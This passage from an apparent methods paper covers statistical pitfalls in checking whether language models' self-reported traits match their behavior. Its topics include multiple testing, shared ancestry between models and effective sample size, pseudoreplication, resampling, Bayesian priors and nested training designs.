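If all 36 true correlations were zero, a study would still produce 1.8 significant results on average. With 25 models, the strongest observed correlation would typically be about .46 or −.46. A researcher who noticed it afterward could easily find a reason why those two measures should be related.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For the nine validity correlations with 25 models, this raises the correlation needed for significance from .40 to about .54. A true correlation of .50 would then be significant only about 40% of the time.

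Comparing the correlations with each other is harder still. Each validity correlation should be higher than eight others that involve one of its two measures, which makes 72 comparisons. Suppose that self-rated caution correlates at .50 with cautious behavior and at .20 with sociable behavior. With 25 models, the difference in $z$ is 0.35. If the two correlations were independent, the standard error of this difference would be $\sqrt{2/22} = 0.30$, so the difference would be far from significant. They share a measure, which changes the standard error somewhat. With 25 models, a table can therefore reveal large problems, such as traits that all correlate at .90, but it can't confirm finer differences between correlations.

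### Models with common ancestors

Fisher's interval assumes independent cases. In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species violate this assumption because they inherit characteristics from common ancestors. In his worst case, 40 species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each. If the species within each group are nearly alike, a plot with 40 points contains little more than two independent cases, and a straight line always fits two points.

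Language models are related through their training. Developers fine-tune several assistants from one base model, reuse data and training methods from one generation to the next, and train on much of the same public text as their competitors. Two models from one company may therefore describe themselves similarly and behave similarly, even if neither trait causes the other.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, introduced an early method for inferring these relations from outputs alone. It borrows a distance measure from population genetics. A short piece of unfinished text plays the part of a gene, and the different ways models continue it are the variants of that gene. Each model continues every text many times, which gives an estimate $P(a \mid g)$ of how often it produces continuation $a$ after text $g$. The similarity of two models is

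$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and their distance is $-\log S$. Suppose there is just one text, which the first model continues with "ice" 60% of the time and "tea" 40%, and the second with "ice" 30% and "tea" 70%. Then $S$ is .46/√(.52 × .58) = .84 and the distance is 0.18. Identical habits give a distance of zero.

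Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 continuations each balanced cost and precision well. Because models split words into tokens differently, they compared only the first four characters of each continuation. A standard algorithm then turned the distances between models into a family tree. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, the method grouped known families mostly correctly. For five Mistral models with a documented history, the tree had the right shape.

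The method detects similarity between models, which can have causes other than common descent. For example, two companies that train on the same data could produce models that look related. This may be an advantage for a validity correlation, because resemblance between cases is a problem whatever its cause.

### Do models from different companies count as independent?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers. They estimated how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts shared by measuring how much better a compression program could shorten the answers together than separately. Pairs whose answers shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong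 answers was −.22 (interval −.31 to −.12), after adjusting for the models' capability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Resemblance on one kind of task therefore weakly predicts resemblance on another.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .74 to .82. The evidence is less clear on whether models from the same family are more alike than models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the results of 17 vision-language models on individual questions correlated at .67 within families and .53 between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models making numerical estimates, with no clear difference between pairs from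 the same family and other pairs. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), models from the same line differed about half as much as models from different lines, but only five lines had more than one model. Shared post-training may also matter more than shared family, as the title of *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) suggests.

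These results can look worse for validity research than they are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models used as judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes, because their errors correlated at .39 on average:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times .39} = 2.18$$

This formula applies to an average or a vote, where an error common to all nine judges never cancels, but an error common to all the models does cancel in a correlation across them, because a correlation uses only deviations from the mean. Resemblance between related models therefore matters only as far as it exceeds their resemblance to the other models in the sample. In *Hidden Clones*, for example, .53 of the variance is common to all the models and another .14 is common to a family. Removing the .53 leaves .47, of which the family accounts for .14/.47 = 30%.

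### Counting related models

Suppose that a sample has $N$ models in families of $m$ models each. Let $\rho_x$ be the correlation between two members of a family on the self-report, relative to the whole sample, and let $\rho_y$ be the equivalent for behavior. Write both scores as deviations from the mean with a variance of 1. The numerator of the correlation is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$. If self-report and behavior are unrelated, this sum has a variance of

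$$\sum_i\sum_j \text{E}[x_i x_j]\,\text{E}[y_i y_j] = N\,[1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho_y]$$

because each model contributes 1 for itself and $\rho_x\rho_y$ for each of its $m-1$ relatives. With independent models, the variance would be just $N$. Related models therefore give about the same precision as a smaller number of independent ones, which is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

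For 25 models in five families of five, with $\rho_x = \rho_y = .5$, the denominator is 1 + 4 × .25 = 2, so the 25 models count as about 12.5 independent models. For an observed correlation of .50, the confidence interval widens from [.13, .75] to [−.09, .83], which includes zero, so the correlation is no longer significant.

| Resemblance within families, self-report and behavior | Effective number of models |
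|---|---|
| .0 and .5 | 25 |
| .2 and .2 | 21.6 |
| .5 and .5 | 12.5 |
| .8 and .8 | 7.0 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 5 |

The effective number of models equals the actual number if relatives resemble one another on only one of the measures, and falls to five, the number of families, if relatives are identical on both. Researchers rarely know these resemblances in advance, so it makes sense to calculate the effective number for several plausible degrees of resemblance.

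When families differ in size, $m$ is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by $N$, and the effective number falls further. With a resemblance of .5 on both measures, one family of 13 models plus 12 unrelated models would count as about 10 independent models, fewer than if the 25 were split into five equal families. Contreras's sample is better balanced, with 25 models from 17 developers. If four developers supplied three models each and the others one, it would count as about 20.

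The formula is an approximation that works best with many families and a weak true correlation. It treats all members of a family as equally close. In linguistics, *Computational Typology* (2025) criticizes analyses that only sort languages into families, because they also ignore the structure inside each family. Linguists increasingly use a full family tree instead, as in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022). A tree may fit language models less well, because a developer can combine two models or train one on text written by another company's model. A distance matrix such as PhyloLM's doesn't require choosing a single tree.

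### Why more prompts don't make more models

Running each model under more conditions is much easier than finding more models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the error Lin described, which is counting repeated answers as separate participants. It compares a model that answers 40 prompts to a person who reads 40 sentences but is still one participant.

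More answers make each model's score more reliable. For verbosity in Contreras's study, four times as many human ratings would raise the ratings' reliability from .31 to about .64, and their highest possible correlation with self-report from .56 to .80. The correlation would still be uncertain because the study has only 25 models.

The same applies to the average of within-model correlations. Let $\tau$ be the true spread of these correlations between models, and suppose that each of $M$ models has $k$ independent conditions. In units of $z$, the standard error of the average is

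$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 1/(k-3)}{M}}$$

More conditions shrink the second term in the numerator and leave $\tau^2$ as it is. The table uses a true spread of .4.

| Conditions per model | 11 models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .17 | .08 |
| 54 | .13 | .06 |
| 1,000 | .12 | .06 |

With 11 models, the standard error never falls below $.4/\sqrt{11} = .12$.

Kocielnik and colleagues' main intervals leave out $\tau$. Over all four tasks, they report an average correlation of .25 with an interval from .22 to .28, although the averages for single models ranged from −.53 to .75. The narrow interval is correct for these 11 models, assuming independent conditions. It estimates how well self-report and behavior would agree, on average, if someone ran the same models again under similar conditions. If the true spread across models were .4, the interval for models in general would be roughly −.02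 to .52.

The researchers also ran analyses that treat the model as the unit. For sycophancy in one conversation, the average correlation is .47, with an interval from .39 to .53. A regression that accounts for the grouping of runs by model gives a slope of .53, with an interval from .09 to .98. The widths are only roughly comparable because a slope and an average correlation are different quantities, but the second interval is about six times as wide, which is too large a difference to ignore.

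Someone who wants to use the questionnaire on one new model needs a prediction interval, which gives the range where that model's correlation is likely to fall. If the correlations average .25 with a standard deviation of .4, about a quarter of new models will have a negative correlation. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of the average but wouldn't change that proportion.

The distinction also applies to correlations across models. A buyer choosing among the 25 models in a study only has to worry about measurement error. Fisher's interval is for someone who wants to apply the result to other models, and it assumes the 25 are a random sample. But researchers usually pick well-known models that are available at the time, and next year's models may be trained differently. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends treating results from very few models as a description of the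 models tested.

### Checking with the models at hand

The easiest check is to leave out one model family at a time and repeat the analysis. When Contreras did this, no correlation of .20 or more changed sign. But the verbosity scale depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, the items that defined it had a similarity of only .61 to the original pattern, far below the .85 that counts as a fair match. Verbosity is also the trait on which self-report agreed best with human ratings, so this partial success needs testing on other models. Leaving out a family shows whether the result depends on that family, but it can't reveal an influence that all the families share, and it doesn't narrow the interval.

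Resampling models gives a confidence interval for the correlation without assuming that scores are normally distributed. The researcher draws 25 models at random from the original 25, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, calculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. About 36% of the samples omit any given model, so a correlation that depends on one model will often fall sharply in those samples.

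Resampling the right unit is essential. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs of models, but each model appeared in 37 of them, so they resampled the 38 models. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family*, resampling whole combinations of models gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling single conversations. If models from the same family resemble one another, researchers should resample whole families, though five families allow only 126 different draws. Resampling can also make small samples look too precise. For Contreras's guardedness correlation of −.14, the resampled interval has an upper limit of .16, while Fisher's formula gives .27. Resampling "does not increase the cross-model N," as *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes about its comparisons of 26 to 29 models.

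For very small groups, that study compares the observed correlation with every possible pairing of the two sets of scores. With $N$ models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/N!$. This is .083 for four models, so even a perfect ranking of four models can't be significant at the .05 level.

### Adding structure or prior knowledge

A multilevel statistical model estimates separately how much scores vary between families of language models, between models in a family, and between runs of one model. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses such a model for mathematical problems in different languages, with separate terms for family, model and model variant. Unlike an analysis that leaves families out, this approach uses every language model in one estimate, with an interval that accounts for the grouping.

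A small sample of models provides little information about how much models vary. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried to let the effects of context and wording differ between models. The software returned a singular fit, which usually means that it estimated some of the variation as zero or couldn't separate it from other variation. The study therefore reports a simpler analysis in which models differ only in their overall level. This is a common solution, but if the effects differ between models, the simpler analysis gives intervals that are too narrow for conclusions about new models.

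Bayesian analysis adds what the researcher believed beforehand, in the form of a prior distribution. Suppose that the prior for $z$ is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that it puts 95% of the probability on correlations between −.53 and .53. The estimate of $z$ is then the observed value multiplied by

$$\frac{n-3}{n-3+1/0.3^2}$$

An observed correlation of .50 shrinks to .21 with ten models, .35 with 25 and .43 with 56. This shrinkage counteracts the exaggeration in small samples, but it underestimates relations that really are strong.

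*Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors* (2023) used simulation to test how much priors help. For a true correlation of .20, a sample needed 66 cases to have a 95% chance of showing the right sign. A weak prior centered on zero did not change that number, while a moderately informative one reduced it to 35. But the simulation centered its informative priors on the true correlation, which nobody knows for models, and a prior taken from research on people could be badly wrong. Researchers should at least report how the result changes under several priors.

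Preregistration guards against choosing which correlation to emphasize after seeing the results. If the researcher names one validity correlation before collecting the data, the significance threshold with 25 models stays at .40 instead of rising to .54 or higher, and the other 35 correlations become exploratory. Contreras preregistered his study and lists where he departed from the plan. Preregistration makes a surprising result more believable, but it doesn't narrow the confidence interval.

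Building a questionnaire also involves selection. Plisiecki and colleagues chose the best wording of each item using 41 models. With that many models, a correlation has a standard error of about .16, so some wordings could have been chosen by chance. They therefore split the models into groups of 21 and 20 a hundred times, each time repeating the whole selection in one group and measuring reliability in the other. Reliability in the second group was within .03 of the original value. This test is easier to pass when related models fall in both groups, so a stricter version would keep each model family in one group.

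### Variants nested in several base models

Existing models limit what any analysis can show, but researchers can train new ones. In a nested design, they take several base models and train variants of each toward different trait levels. They then calculate the validity correlation within each base model and average the results. Variants of one base model share its ancestry, so ancestry can't explain the differences between them. Felsenstein's remedy also compared relatives with one another and kept only what had changed after they separated.

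*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of grammar, trained 72 language models independently, three for each of 24 combinations of training conditions. With three models per combination, the effect of a condition can be separated from chance differences between training runs. A study of traits should also train more than one model at each level of a trait, or it may mistake chance differences for the effect of the trait.

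With a fixed budget, using more base models means training fewer variants of each. Suppose a researcher can train 60 variants and the true correlations have a spread of .3 between base models.

| Base models | Variants of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | .22 |
| 6 | 10 | .20 |
| 10 | 6 | .21 |

The differences are small, so there is little reason to use only three base models, which would provide almost no information about how much the correlation varies. The base models should also come from different developers, since six sizes of Qwen3 are themselves related.

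Even a standard error of .20 is large, about the same as for a single correlation across 25 independent models. The nested design rules out common ancestry as an explanation, but it is no more precise, and its correlation describes differences that training produced. Researchers still need to collect more existing assistants to find out whether the measures also rank them correctly.
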